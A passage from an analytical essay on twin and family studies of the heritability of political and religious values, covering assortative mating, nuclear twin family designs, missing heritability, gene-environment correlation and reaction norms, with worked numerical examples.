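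The clearest sign that twins influence each other would be that they grow less alike as they lose touch. Felson cites a 1990 Finnish study by Kaprio and colleagues that found this for neuroticism. A similar study of political or religious attitudes would need to ask the same twins several times over many years about their views and how often they talk.

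## Assortative mating and studies of whole twin families

The close bond between identical twins pushes heritability estimates up. The twin formulas also assume that the twins' parents are no more alike genetically, for the trait in question, than two strangers. Fraternal twins share half of the additive variance only if this is true, and when it is false, heritability estimates usually come out too low. Many couples are very alike in their politics and religion. Geneticists call the tendency of partners to resemble each other in a trait assortative mating.

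### How similar parents change the sums

Fraternal twins are normally alike genetically because they share some of the DNA they got from their mother and some of the DNA they got from their father. If the parents are alike in a heritable trait, they also tend to carry variants that push the trait in the same direction. The DNA one twin got from the mother then also resembles the DNA the other got from the father, so the twins are more alike genetically for this trait than the formulas allow. Identical twins are unaffected because they already have all of A in common.

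Sunde, Eftedal and colleagues (2024), in *Genetic similarity between relatives provides evidence on the presence and history of assortative mating*, worked out how large the effect is. Give each person a genetic score, the sum of the effects of all their variants on the trait, and let m be the correlation between partners' scores. Once couples have matched equally strongly for many generations, siblings' scores correlate at (1 + m)/2. If partners match directly on the trait, m equals the partners' correlation in the trait multiplied by h², because a person's trait reflects their genes only in part. The twin equations become:

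rMZ = A + C

rDZ = ½(1 + m)A + C

Subtracting the equation for fraternal twins from the one for identical twins gives A(1 − m) = 2(rMZ − rDZ). The right-hand side is 0.40 in the running example. If the parents' respect for authority correlates at 0.45, m is 0.45A, so A(1 − 0.45A) = 0.40, which gives A ≈ 0.52. That leaves about 0.08 for C, while E stays at 0.40. The fraternal twins' genetic scores correlate at about 0.62 instead of 0.50.

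The classical formulas therefore counted 0.12 of genetic influence as shared environment. Under these formulas, any similarity between fraternal twins beyond half of A counts as shared environment.

The correction depends heavily on how heritable the trait is to begin with. For the average correlations that Polderman and colleagues found for social values, 0.49 and 0.41, the same partner correlation raises A only from 0.16 to 0.17. With a partner correlation of 0.58, the running example gives A = 0.63 and C = −0.03, but C cannot be negative. Either partners resemble each other partly for reasons other than direct matching, or something besides additive genes contributes to the gap between identical and fraternal twins.

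### How alike partners are, and why

A partner correlation of 0.58 is typical for political values. It was the average in *Evidence of correlations between human partners based on systematic reviews and meta-analyses* (Horwitz, Balbona and colleagues, 2023), which combined 480 partner correlations from 199 studies. The average was 0.56 for religiosity and 0.55 for educational attainment. For the five main personality traits, it ranged from 0.08 for extraversion to 0.21 for openness to experience.

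Partners in a large American survey also resembled each other much more in their attitudes than in extraversion. *Not by Twins Alone* (Hatemi, Hibbing and colleagues, 2010) compared the answers of 5,160 couples to 28 short attitude items. Partners' answers correlated at 0.65 on school prayer, 0.63 on abortion and 0.25 on censorship, and the average over all 28 items was about 0.41. Their extraversion correlated at 0.005.

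These correlations don't say how couples came to be alike, and the twin correction depends on that. There are at least three possibilities:

- *Direct matching.* People choose partners who share the trait. Their genes for it then correlate, and the correction above applies.
- *Matching on social background.* People meet partners at the same church or in the same town, and the background shapes their attitudes. If it has nothing to do with the genes behind those attitudes, m is zero and A stays at 0.40. The parents' agreement may give their children a more uniform upbringing, but this belongs in C anyway.
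- *Convergence.* Partners grow more alike after they meet. This has no genetic consequences either.

Partner correlations probably come from a mixture of direct matching and other causes. If direct matching produced only half of a 0.45 correlation, A in the running example would be 0.44 and C would be 0.16. Horwitz and colleagues also describe partners choosing each other for a different trait that is more closely tied to the genes in question than to the environment, and they cite evidence of this for education in the UK Biobank, a large British health study. When this happens, m is higher than the partner correlation multiplied by h², and the correction above is too small.

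For political attitudes, the evidence mostly favours direct matching. Hatemi and colleagues cite a 1986 study by Martin and colleagues which found that spouses' similarity comes mainly from choice, and add that for most attitudes, spouses do not become more alike over time. Spouses' attitudes also remained correlated among couples with the same denomination, churchgoing, income or education, so those backgrounds do not explain the correlations. For other traits, background matters more. Sjaarda and Kutalik (2023), in *Partner choice, confounding and trait convergence all contribute to phenotypic partner similarity*, used genetic variants to test for partner choice in 51,664 British couples. They found it for 64 of 118 traits, but for 40 of those, partners were more alike than choice alone would explain, and household income accounted for about 30% of the correlations between partners.

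If people choose partners who resemble them in heritable traits, partners should also be genetically similar for those traits. Sunde and colleagues tested this in 47,135 Norwegian couples using polygenic indices, scores that add up the estimated effects of many variants in a person's DNA. Partners' indices correlated for nine of 16 traits, most strongly for education (0.14). For education, the indices correlated at 0.56 between siblings and 0.20 between first cousins, compared with the 0.50 and 0.125 expected under random mating. Current indices capture genetic influence poorly, so the true genetic correlations are probably larger. The study covered traits such as height, depression and education, so applying its findings to values is an inference, though partners are about as alike in political values as in education.

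The formula may also overstate how alike siblings are genetically. In the Norwegian data, the genetic variance for education was still growing from parents to children, as it does when a population has not been matching for long. Sunde and colleagues estimated the equivalent of about three generations of steady matching. Until that variance stops growing, the genetic correlation between siblings is lower than (1 + m)/2. If the twins' parents in the running example were the first generation to match, the fraternal genetic correlation would be about 0.54, and A would be 0.44.

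Assortative mating and unequal environments can also cancel out. Felson's adjustments implied that shared experience adds about 0.03 to the correlation between identical twins. The table sets out the running example under each set of assumptions, always with correlations of 0.60 and 0.40:

| Assumption | A | C |
|---|---|---|
| Parents no more alike than strangers | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Direct matching at 0.45 for many generations | 0.52 | 0.08 |
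| Direct matching at 0.45, starting with the twins' parents | 0.44 | 0.16 |
| Half of the 0.45 from direct matching, for many generations | 0.44 | 0.16 |
| Direct matching at 0.45 for many generations, and 0.03 from unequal environments | 0.42 | 0.15 |

With both errors at these sizes, the uncorrected heritability is nearly right, although largely by luck.

### Adding parents and siblings to the twins

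Researchers can estimate some of these quantities if they also question the twins' relatives. In a nuclear twin family design they add parents, and often ordinary brothers and sisters. They compare the parents' answers to measure how strongly couples match. Ordinary siblings share as many genes as fraternal twins do but were not born together, so any extra likeness between fraternal twins comes from being twins. Researchers estimate cultural transmission, in which children learn their parents' attitudes, from the resemblance between parents and children that genes don't account for.

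Hatemi and colleagues applied this design to a survey that put items from the Wilson–Patterson scale to nearly 30,000 American twins and relatives, most of them in 1986. Nearly 4,000 of the twins, all aged 50 or over, answered again about two years later, so the researchers could separate measurement error from the unshared environment.

Averaged over the 28 attitudes, the reported correlations for women were 0.47 for identical twins, 0.32 for fraternal twins, 0.26 for ordinary sisters, and 0.26 for mothers and daughters. Fraternal twins were slightly more alike than ordinary sisters, although both kinds of pairs share about half their genes. All the relatives who share about half their genes were much less alike than identical twins.

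Hatemi and colleagues' full model included all these effects and assortative mating, and gave the following shares of the variance:

| Attitude | Additive genetic, men / women | Learned from parents, men / women | Measurement error, men / women |
|---|---|---|---|
| School prayer | 0.70 / 0.64 | 0.02 / 0.00 | 0.14 / 0.14 |
| X-rated movies | 0.69 / 0.62 | 0.07 / 0.04 | 0.31 / 0.39 |
| Death penalty | 0.38 / 0.47 | 0.02 / 0.01 | 0.22 / 0.20 |
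| Unmarried couples living together | 0.40 / 0.84 | 0.03 / 0.03 | 0.41 / 0.23 |
| Federal housing | 0.17 / 0.39 | 0.00 / 0.03 | 0.46 / 0.43 |
| All 28 items combined | 0.58 / 0.34 | 0.01 / 0.09 | 0.38 / 0.34 |
| Party identification | 0.13 / 0.10 | 0.16 / 0.22 | not measured |

Most of the genetic shares fell between 0.3 and 0.7. Hatemi and colleagues concluded that genes account for more of the variation in attitudes than twin-only studies had suggested. They attributed this mainly to the corrections for assortative mating and measurement error. Party identification was the exception, with more of the variation due to learning from parents than to genes.

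Some of these figures are hard to take at face value. The components for X-rated movies add up to 1 only because the model includes a negative covariance between genes and environment, which is −0.26 for men. The correlation on this item was 0.34 between brothers, but only 0.25 between fathers and sons and 0.15 between mothers and sons. A large genetic share seems compatible with such weak resemblance between parents and children only if parents' influence works against the genes they pass on. That may happen in some families, but it would be odd if it were generally true. Perhaps different genes matter at different ages, or the question meant something else to an older generation. Hatemi and colleagues did not model changes with age, and they acknowledge that such changes could weaken the resemblance between parents and children.

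They also regard their results as a test of the equal environments assumption. Only six of 56 tests found a significant effect of being a twin, and chance alone would produce about three. They argue that an effect limited to identical twins could go undetected only if fraternal twins had no environment in common at all. This doesn't seem right, because the model estimates the effect of being a twin by comparing fraternal twins with ordinary siblings, then applies that estimate to identical twins as well. If identical twins have a special bond that fraternal twins lack, as Joseph claims, the comparison cannot detect it, and the model counts its effects as genetic.

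Better evidence against a special bond comes from an earlier study of twins aged 8 to 18, by some of the same researchers, which Hatemi and colleagues cite. Identical and fraternal twins were equally alike in their political attitudes throughout adolescence, and identical twins were more alike only after they had left home. A bond formed in childhood should have made identical twins more alike while they still lived at home. But identical twins may talk to each other more than fraternal twins do after leaving home, so the finding does not rule out influence between adult twins.

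### When parents pass on values by teaching

Parents and children share both genes and a home, so learning can look like heredity. *Missing compared to what?*, an essay by Feldman and Ramachandran (2018), describes a model that Feldman published with Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza in the 1970s, in which a child's trait depends on the child's genes and also directly on the parents' traits. The model produces correlations between relatives that could easily be mistaken for evidence of high heritability.

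Assumptions about mating and cultural transmission can greatly change estimates of the heritability of IQ. Newton Morton's group at the University of Hawaii first estimated it at 0.75 and then at 0.67, using models with random mating and no cultural transmission. In the late 1970s, other researchers included both cultural transmission and assortative mating and got about 0.3, with nearly as much for cultural inheritance. A new analysis by Morton's group in 1982 also gave 0.31, with 0.42 for culture. Feldman and Ramachandran attribute part of the fall to some later models dropping the assumption that identical and fraternal twins have equally similar environments.

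The same kind of model has not had that effect on estimates for attitudes. Martin and colleagues applied one to twins and spouses in 1986 and estimated the genetic share of radicalism among British men at 72% and the cultural share at zero. For British women, they estimated a genetic share of 24% and a cultural share of 12%. They estimated the genetic share of conservatism in Australia at 56% for men and 69% for women, with a cultural share of zero for both. Hatemi and colleagues found little cultural transmission for anything but party identification.

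However, these low cultural shares depend on how much more alike identical twins are than fraternal twins. Researchers who have no adopted children in their data use that difference to estimate the genetic share, and attribute to teaching only the remaining resemblance between parents and children. An error in the measured difference therefore causes an error in the cultural share.

Suppose parents and children in the running example correlate at 0.38. If partners match directly on the trait and correlate at 0.45, genes alone would produce a parent–child correlation of A(1 + 0.45)/2. The 0.45 is there because each parent also resembles the other parent, who supplies the rest of the child's genes. If A is 0.52, this comes to 0.38 and leaves nothing for teaching to explain. But if unequal environments had added 0.05 to the identical-twin correlation, A would be only 0.36. Genes would then account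 for about 0.26 of the parent–child correlation, and the remaining 0.12 or so would probably come from what parents teach.

This is one reason to give weight to the adoption study by Willoughby and colleagues, which did not rely on comparing identical and fraternal twins. It found that parents pass on most political attitudes through the home as well as through genes. Genetic differences probably do matter for attitudes, as the nuclear family models indicate, but those models probably underestimate what children learn from their parents.

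### Why DNA-based estimates are lower

Researchers can also estimate heritability from DNA, without twins. They take a large sample of people who are not close relatives, measure how much DNA each pair shares, and check whether pairs who share slightly more are also slightly more alike in the trait. These estimates are usually well below those from twins, and geneticists call the difference missing heritability. Schwaba, Nivard and colleagues (2025), in *Personality Genomics*, put the heritability of personality traits at 30–60% in twin and family studies, but at about 10% when they count only the effects of common variants. Feldman and Ramachandran note a shortfall for economic and political preferences too.

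One explanation is that many of the relevant variants are too rare for ordinary DNA studies to pick up. Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes*, using the whole genomes of 347,630 people in the UK Biobank. Averaged over 34 traits, none of which was a value or an attitude, common variants accounted for 68% of the heritability estimated from relatives in the same sample, and rare variants for another 20%.

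If rare variants explained the gap for values, the twin estimates would be right, but the variants contributing to a conviction would often differ among the people who hold it. That would fit better with many small influences on temperament and circumstances than with a gene for the conviction itself.

Wainschtein and colleagues compared their DNA results with estimates from relatives such as siblings and cousins, not twins, so the 88% does not show that twin estimates are right. According to *The Good News Is That One Side Has Definitively Won The Missing Heritability Debate* (2025), an Astral Codex Ten blog post about the study, these family estimates were only about 60% as high as typical twin estimates. By that figure, whole-genome data account for only about half of the heritability that twin studies report.

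Another possible explanation is non-additive genetic effects, which DNA studies mostly miss because they usually add up the effects of single variants. If these effects were large for values, siblings, parents and children would be much less than half as alike as identical twins. Hatemi and colleagues found only a hint of this pattern in ten of their 56 comparisons, and these relatives were about half as alike as identical twins.

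Their results for attitudes differ from earlier ones for personality, where studies of twins and siblings have found clear signs of non-additive genetic effects. If attitudes were heritable mostly because personality is, they should show the same signs. Assortative mating may hide these signs, though, because it makes siblings, parents and children more alike in attitudes but hardly affects personality.

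The remaining explanation is that twin studies overestimate heritability. The geneticist Sasha Gusev argues for it in *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered* (2025), an essay in his newsletter The Infinitesimal. He compares three methods, applied to different samples and largely different traits. The first is the whole-genome method. In the second, researchers test whether siblings who by chance share more than half of their DNA are more alike than siblings who share less. In the third, they compare people's DNA with their parents' and use only the variation that chance decided at conception. Each method gave an average heritability of about 30%, while twin studies of similar traits gave 50–60%.

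Astral Codex Ten objects that the DNA estimates are also low for traits like white blood cell counts, where it is hard to see how couples could match. It seems equally hard to see how treating twins alike could inflate the twin estimates for such traits. Poor measurement is another possible cause of low DNA estimates. The short reasoning test in the UK Biobank has a reliability of only 0.61, and correcting for that would raise its heritability from roughly 0.33 to 0.55. Measurement error made up 14% to 53% of the variance in Hatemi and colleagues' single attitude items, so DNA estimates for such items would also come out low.

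Assortative mating doesn't help explain why twin studies give higher heritability estimates than DNA studies. Sunde and colleagues point out that it lowers estimates from classical twin studies and raises some estimates from DNA. In Wainschtein and colleagues' data, one method's estimate of the heritability of education fell from 0.46 to 0.35 after they adjusted for assortative mating. They also had to adjust for where people lived, because some variants are more common in regions where people stay in school longer. Religion and party loyalty also vary by region, so DNA studies of values in unrelated people would probably need the same adjustment.

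If twin studies of values were inflated as much as Gusev estimates for the average trait, the running example's heritability would be about 0.20. With direct matching at 0.45, something other than genes would then have to add about 0.11 to the identical-twin correlation. That is more than three times what Felson's adjustments suggest, but not far above the 0.09 implied by the Minnesota twins' friendships. The shared environment would be about 0.29, so the home would matter more than genes for what people come to respect.

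The sibling method could distinguish between these possibilities for values, because chance at conception determines which siblings share more DNA, and no parent or friend can influence it. But it needs very large samples. Gusev cites a study by Markel and colleagues that estimated the heritability of education at 7.6% from about 80,000 sibling pairs, with a standard error of 9.5 percentage points. Reducing that error to about 5 points for a political attitude would take roughly 300,000 sibling pairs who had all answered the same questions.

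## Gene-environment correlation

Even if the corrections all worked out and genetic differences really did account for 40% of the variance in respect for authority, we would still not know how genes influence that value. Some of their influence may come through other people. People with different genes often end up in different surroundings, which geneticists call gene-environment correlation. *Genotype-Environment Correlation in the Era of DNA* describes it as genetic influence on exposure to environments. It differs from gene-environment interaction, which is genetic influence on how people respond to environments.

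Genes also influence events that sound like bad luck. Barlow, in *Nature vs. nurture is nonsense*, cites a study of 2,315 twin pairs in which genetic differences accounted for 33% of the variance in whether people had been robbed or assaulted in the past year, and 39% of the variance in financial stress. The influence is indirect, as with divorce, and *Nurture might be nature* traces it to personality, behaviour and thinking. Genes may also affect what people remember. Among Finnish twins, genetic differences accounted for 25–30% of the variance in how warm, controlling or abusive they remembered their mothers being. Barlow notes that it can be hard to tell whether genes changed what happened or only how people saw it.

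### Passive, evocative and active correlation

Robert Plomin, John DeFries and John Loehlin distinguished three kinds of gene-environment correlation in 1977.

Passive correlation arises without any action by the child, because parents provide both the child's genes and the child's home. *Annual Research Review* gives the example of a parent whose genes contribute to a hostile manner. The child inherits some of those genes and also grows up with the hostility. Values could be passed on in the same way. Parents with an orderly temperament may keep strict rules and go to church every Sunday, and their children inherit some of that temperament and also grow up with the rules. An adopted child in the same house would grow up with the rules but not inherit the parents' genes.

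In evocative correlation, which some researchers call reactive, other people respond to a child's genetically influenced traits, as the teachers did when they scolded the restless twins. A calm, cooperative girl may instead get praise and small privileges, and come to think of people in charge as fair.

Active correlation arises from people's own choices. A young man who dislikes uncertainty may join the cadets, where others tell him that discipline matters. Kandler, Instinske and Bell (2025), in *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation*, describe young conservatives who choose friends and news sources that support their existing leanings.

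### Where the twin formulas put each kind

The classical twin design assumes that genes and shared environment are uncorrelated. Dolan, Huijskens and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Polygenic Risk Scores in the ACE Twin Model*, set out what happens when they are not. The variance of a sum includes twice the covariance of its parts, a measure of how far the parts rise and fall together. If K is the covariance between children's genetic scores and the homes they grow up in, the total variance is A + C + E + 2K. Each twin's genes covary with the home that both twins share, and this is equally true of identical and fraternal twins. The two equations become:

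rMZ = A + C + 2K

rDZ = ½A + C + 2K

Subtracting one correlation from the other removes 2K along with C, so the estimate of A is unaffected, but the estimate of C is really C + 2K. In the running example, the formulas give 0.20 for C. If K were 0.05, half of that 0.20 would come from the match between children's genes and their homes. K can also be negative, for instance if naturally defiant parents have defiant children and then discipline them harder. The estimate of C is then too low, and the correlations may wrongly suggest non-additive genetic effects.

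Dolan and colleagues propose measuring K by adding polygenic indices to twin data. If people with higher indices also tend to grow up in more favourable homes, the index should predict the trait better than genetic effects alone would allow. In their simulations with 1,000 identical and 1,000 fraternal twin pairs, the chance of detecting a real covariance between genes and home environment ranged from 22% to 95%. It was highest when the covariance was large and the index explained at least a tenth of the variance in the trait, which is probably more than current indices explain for attitudes. The method also can't show how the covariance came about.

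Evocative and active correlation mostly go into A instead. Suppose that children who are one standard deviation higher in genetic score are 0.40 standard deviations higher in respect for authority because of their own reactions to the world, and another 0.23 higher because adults treat them differently. The total effect is 0.63, and its square, about 0.40, is the share of the variance that the score explains. Identical twins have the same score and so provoke the same treatment, while fraternal twins' scores correlate at only 0.50. The effect of adults' treatment therefore follows the same pattern as the rest of A, and the formulas give a heritability of 0.40.

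If adults now begin to treat all children alike, the genetic variance falls to 0.40 squared, or 0.16, and the total variance falls from 1 to 0.76. Heritability drops to 0.16 ÷ 0.76, or about 0.21, although no child's DNA has changed.

Some active gene-environment correlation is counted as shared environment (C). If one twin joins a youth group because it suits him and his fraternal brother joins to be with him, the group makes them more alike regardless of their genes.

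Critics have treated gene-environment correlation as an error in the twin method. Shultziner argued that identical twins are alike because they choose similar surroundings and react to them in similar ways, not because of their genes. Verhulst and Hatemi (2013), in *Gene-Environment Interplay in Twin Models*, replied that this was a misunderstanding. If twins make similar choices because their genes are alike, it makes little sense to offer those choices as an alternative to a genetic explanation. It is harder to say whether the resulting similarity should be called "genetic", and the best-known example makes that label look absurd.

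### Red hair and reading scores

In 1972 the sociologist Christopher Jencks and his colleagues imagined a nation that refuses to send red-haired children to school. These children would read badly, so the genes for red hair could be said to lower reading scores. Identical twins have the same natural hair colour, so both would go to school or both would stay at home, whereas one fraternal twin might go while the other stayed at home. Jencks and his colleagues pointed out that the usual methods of estimating heritability would attribute the entire effect to genes.

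The example also applies to values. Suppose that teachers in such a country let red-haired children into school but humiliate them, and that these children grow up with contempt for authority. Twin studies would find the contempt heritable, and DNA studies would link it to hair-colour variants. Someone who didn't know how the teachers behaved might conclude that some people are born with contempt for authority. In a country where teachers didn't care about hair colour, the same variants would have no connection with views of authority.

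Lynch and Bourrat (2017), in *Interpreting Heritability Causally*, trace a long dispute over whether such correlations count as genetic or environmental. Nearly everybody counts passive correlation as environmental, because the genes that shaped the home were the parents' and not the child's. Most writers also call the red-haired children's failure environmental. They disagree about active correlation. The geneticists Jinks and Fulker counted it as genetic in 1970, asking how anybody could get a dull person to choose as stimulating an environment as a bright person does. The philosopher Ned Block counted neither evocative nor active correlation as genetic. He called heritability "direct" if the causal chain from gene to trait stays inside the body and "indirect" if it passes through the outside world, and he accepted only direct heritability as valid. The philosopher Neven Sesardic judged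 each case by common sense.

Lynch and Bourrat object that evocative and active correlation have the same causal structure, because in both, genetic differences change people's surroundings and the surroundings change the trait. They illustrate the active kind with imaginary children who inherit a fondness for the musty smell of books, and so surround themselves with books, read more than other children and do better on IQ tests. Anyone who calls these children's scores genetic should call the red-haired children's scores genetic too.

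They reach this position by redefining "phenotype" and "environment". Following the biologist David Haig, they define a phenotype as all the effects a genotype has compared with some alternative, wherever those effects occur, and the environment as whatever the alternatives have in common. A beaver's dam can then be part of the beaver's phenotype, and the books around a child who likes their smell, or the schooling that a red-haired child misses, can be part of the child's. On these definitions, heritability should include every effect that starts with a difference in the person's own genes.

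Their formula doesn't quite do this. It takes the genetic variance and adds twice the covariance between genes and the surroundings they bring about, which gives 0.16 + 0.18 = 0.34 in the example above. This leaves out the 0.05 of variance that those surroundings produce by themselves. The argument seems to require counting that variance too, because it is the whole effect in the red-haired case, where hair colour affects reading only through schooling.

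They also consider a narrower rule, under which a difference counts as genetic only if no change in the environment could remove it. Phenylketonuria makes this rule hard to accept. People who have it cannot process phenylalanine, a component of protein. A special diet can prevent most of the resulting damage to their minds, yet phenylketonuria is a textbook genetic disease. Block's rule is also hard to accept, because a trait like extraversion would hardly count as heritable, since it consists partly in how a person deals with others.

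Lynch and Bourrat think the red-haired case still seems environmental to almost everyone because people confuse causing something with being to blame for it. In a 1992 experiment by Mark Alicke, people read about a speeding driver who had an accident, partly because of another factor. They named the driver as the cause much less often when that factor was a blameworthy person than when it was, say, a branch hiding a stop sign, although the sequence of events was the same. Similarly, readers blame the people who keep the red-haired children out of school, and then treat those people as the only cause.

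Bouchard and colleagues count the effects of environments that twins elicit or seek out as genetic. *A Critical Assessment of the Equal-Environment Assumption of the Twin Method* accepts this for abuse and bullying only if the child victims are the primary causal agents. Lynch and Bourrat's distinction partly answers this objection, because a child's genes can make bullying more likely without the child being responsible for it, but it doesn't answer Joseph's charge of circularity.

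Lynch and Bourrat seem right on the main point. Their reading is consistent and matches what the twin formulas already do. But it means that "heritable" no longer has much to do with "inborn". On this reading, all of the 0.40 could come from how adults treat children with certain looks or manners, and the estimate would still be correct. They accept this, and insist that high heritability does not make a trait unchangeable.

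Block's reading brings the two words closer in meaning, since it excludes whatever genes bring about through other people or chosen company. In the example, it would leave 0.16. But it would still include cases like that of a timid child who takes more comfort than others from a church that everybody attends, so even direct heritability would not show that genes specify the value. Nobody can measure direct heritability at present. Plomin, DeFries and Loehlin wrote in 1977 that it would probably never be possible to assess the effects of evocative and active correlation completely, because no one can record everything around a child that might be correlated with the child's genes. Jencks concluded in 1980 that until researchers know how genes affect particular behaviour, heritability estimates "will tell us almost nothing of importance". That is a little too strong, because the estimates do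 show that genetic differences matter somehow, and the way they change with age may give a hint of how.

### Choosing surroundings with age

Parents decide where small children live, while adults choose their own friends, jobs, towns and partners. The psychologists Sandra Scarr and Kathleen McCartney built a theory of development on this difference. On their theory, passive correlation should matter most in childhood and fade as people gain control over their lives, while active correlation should grow as people look for company and work that suit their dispositions.

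The theory predicts that heritability rises during the years when people leave home. In the example above, the extra 0.23 might come from surroundings that people choose for themselves. At 15 they would have had little chance to choose, so heritability would be about 0.21, rising to 0.40 by 25. The effect of the shared environment should shrink over the same years.

Hatemi, Funk and colleagues (2009), in *Genetic and environmental transmission of political attitudes over a life time*, found a similar pattern. They combined repeated measurements of twins during childhood and adolescence with data from adult twins. Before young adulthood, they found no genetic influence on political attitudes. Between the ages of 9 and 17, the shared family environment accounted for a growing share of the variation. In the early twenties, a sizeable genetic influence appeared among those who had left their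 parents' home, and it remained stable through adult life.

Other studies found similar results. Kandler and colleagues cite a 1997 study of conservatism by Lindon Eaves and colleagues, and a German study of left–right orientation in which passive correlation was lower, and additive genetic variance higher, in young adults than in adolescents. Kornadt, Hufer and colleagues (2018), in *On the genetic and environmental sources of social and political participation*, studied young people's behaviour rather than their attitudes. Genetic effects were mostly higher in young adults, and the twins' shared environment was significant in adolescence.

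Genetic influence on attitudes appeared in people who had moved out, which fits Scarr and McCartney's theory better than a built-in timetable. A late start alone doesn't rule out genetic specification, since beards also appear late and aren't learned, but a beard grows whether or not a young man has moved out. The finding would also fit reward-based accounts, in which people need the freedom to try things before they learn what they find rewarding.

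Several other explanations remain. Genes might specify a political leaning that teenagers don't express because they repeat what their parents say. Young people who leave home may differ from those who stay. The adults also came from a different sample than the teenagers, and many of them presumably grew up in different political times. Willoughby and colleagues could still detect parents' influence on attitudes in offspring over 30.

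### A German study of authoritarianism from 15 to 27

Kandler and colleagues tested the theory on two broad outlooks that underlie many political opinions. Right-wing authoritarianism is a preference for collective security and established conventions over social change. One of their items for measuring it is that obedience, discipline and virtue are the real keys to the good life, so this outlook is close to the respect for authority in the running example. Social dominance orientation is a preference for a society in which some groups rank above others, and for one's own group over others.

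They used data from TwinLife, a long-running study of German twin families selected at random from population registers. Between 2018 and 2020, 5,089 people in 1,440 families answered questions about both outlooks. The participants included 583 complete pairs of identical twins and 615 of same-sex fraternal twins, along with 435 other siblings, 1,173 mothers and 843 fathers. The twins were in three groups with average ages of 15, 21 and 27.

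Because their data included parents and siblings, Kandler and colleagues could fit a nuclear twin family model, which estimates passive correlation separately instead of leaving it in C. They preregistered the predictions that, for each outlook, passive correlation would fall and genetic variance would rise between ages 15 and 27.

The data did not support either prediction. For authoritarianism, a model that kept the genetic and passive components the same at all three ages fitted about as well as one that let them vary (p = 0.37 on the simplest scores). The same comparison for social dominance gave p = 0.67. The genetic component of social dominance tended to be larger in the older groups, but the trend was not statistically significant.

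After correction for measurement error, passive gene-environment correlation accounted for 17% of the variance in authoritarianism, close to the 16% in an earlier German study of older twins. Parents also passed on authoritarianism through the home environment. For social dominance, both effects were negligible, and influences specific to each person accounted for 37% of the variance, compared with 14% for authoritarianism. The total genetic share was similar for both outlooks.

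In the earlier German study, corrected correlations for authoritarianism were 0.88 for identical twins and 0.60 for fraternal twins. The classical formulas would give a genetic share (A) of 0.56 and a shared-environment share (C) of 0.32. The 16% from passive correlation would then make up about half of a twin-only study's estimate of shared environment.

Kandler and colleagues suggest that authoritarianism concerns holding a group together, and so matters within families. Parents who value obedience may build the household around religion and rules, and couples who disagreed about these things would quarrel. Dominance between groups matters more in life outside the home. The explanation is plausible, but they thought of it after seeing the results, and they note that couples may be matching on religion instead of authoritarianism.

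Environments shared only by twins had little effect on authoritarianism at 15, but their effect grew with age and was significant in the adult groups. This growth seems to have caused most of the increase in how much people differed. Scarr and McCartney's theory does not predict this, since twins share less of their daily lives after they leave home. Kandler and colleagues think that twins may discuss politics more once they can vote, or keep the same friends. They also considered whether genes that affect maturing could produce the same pattern, but thought this unlikely because the other siblings were of roughly similar ages and showed no comparable effect.

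Kandler and colleagues measured each outlook weakly, using only four items, and people's answers to them weren't very consistent. Cronbach's alpha, which estimates how much of a score's variance reflects what the items have in common, was 0.59 for authoritarianism and 0.50 for social dominance, so about two-fifths of the variance in the first score and half in the second was noise or peculiar to single questions. The researchers accepted this because each short scale had to cover a broad outlook, and they repeated the analysis with statistically corrected scores. The correction depends on its model being sound, and on one of the two fit measures they report, the corrected models scored 0.88 and 0.84, below the 0.90 that they treat as adequate elsewhere in the study.

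Noise of this kind makes real changes with age harder to see, and the samples were modest, with 553 complete pairs at age 15, 364 at 21 and 281 at 27. The team also had to drop non-additive genetic effects from the model to compare the ages. Finding no rise in genetic variance is therefore weak evidence that there is none. The three groups were born up to 14 years apart and answered only once, so a difference between them could reflect either their age or the times they grew up in.

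Still, the results are hard to reconcile with Hatemi and colleagues' report of no genetic influence in adolescents. If genes explained about the same share of the variation in authoritarianism at 15 as at 27, they affected it while the twins still lived at home. A 15-year-old may already have feelings about obedience but no view on taxes or the death penalty, so genetic influence may appear earlier in authoritarianism than in opinions on policy.

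The growing twin environment also makes it more likely that adult twins influence each other's views. If identical twins do so more than fraternal twins, some of the genetic influence that appeared in the 2009 study when twins left home may come from identical twins staying in contact.

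## Gene-environment interaction and the dependence of heritability on the population

In gene-environment interaction, the effect of a genetic difference depends on the environment, and the effect of an environment depends on a person's genes. For example, a strict teacher may make one child orderly and another rebellious. If genes contribute to that contrast, neither the strictness nor the genes have one fixed effect on respect for authority, and a single heritability figure is harder to interpret.

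### Reaction norms

Biologists describe interactions with reaction norms. A reaction norm lists the trait value that one genotype (a particular set of gene variants) yields in each environment. Suppose that everybody has one of two genotypes, which make people either fearful or calm, and that everybody grows up in one of two towns. In one town the police and teachers are fair, and a frightened child can run to them. In the other they are brutal, and are what the child is frightened of. The average scores for respect for authority might be:

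| Genotype | Town with fair authorities | Town with brutal authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Fearful | 8 | 2 |
| Calm | 5 | 5 |

Each row is a reaction norm. Compared with the calm genotype, the fearful genotype raises respect for authority by 3 points in one town and lowers it by 3 points in the other. Whether the genes for fearfulness make people respect authority more therefore depends on the town.

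Reaction norms also let us state more exactly what genetic specification would mean. If the genome fixed how much a person respects authority, their row would have the same number in every environment that allows normal growth. The sensitivity reading predicts rows like the fearful one, which change with what the adults do. A researcher working only in the first town would see one column, with fearful people at 8 and calm people at 5, and could not tell whether either row was flat.

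The biologist Richard Lewontin gave real reaction norms from fruit flies in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974). Dobzhansky and Spassky had taken chromosomes from a wild population, bred flies with two copies of the same chromosome, and measured how well the larvae survived at 16.5, 21 and 25.5 °C. A few chromosomes led to poor survival at every temperature. Most led to good survival at some temperatures and poor survival at others, and their reaction norms often crossed, so the best chromosome at a low temperature was not the best at a high one. Lewontin thought it impossible to measure such norms for complex human traits, because researchers cannot raise the same genotype in a range of environments. Identical twins raised apart give at most two points on a reaction norm.

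### Where interaction goes in a twin study

The classical twin design has no separate term for interaction, so any interaction is counted in A, C or E, depending on whether siblings share the environment involved.

Suppose half the population lives in each town, and siblings always grow up in the same one. The four averages in the table, 8, 2, 5 and 5, have a variance of 4.5. Half of this, 2.25, comes from the difference between the towns, whose averages are 6.5 and 3.5. The other 2.25 is interaction. Genotype has no average effect, since fearful and calm people both average 5 across the two towns. If chance and measurement error add another 2.25, the total variance is 6.75.

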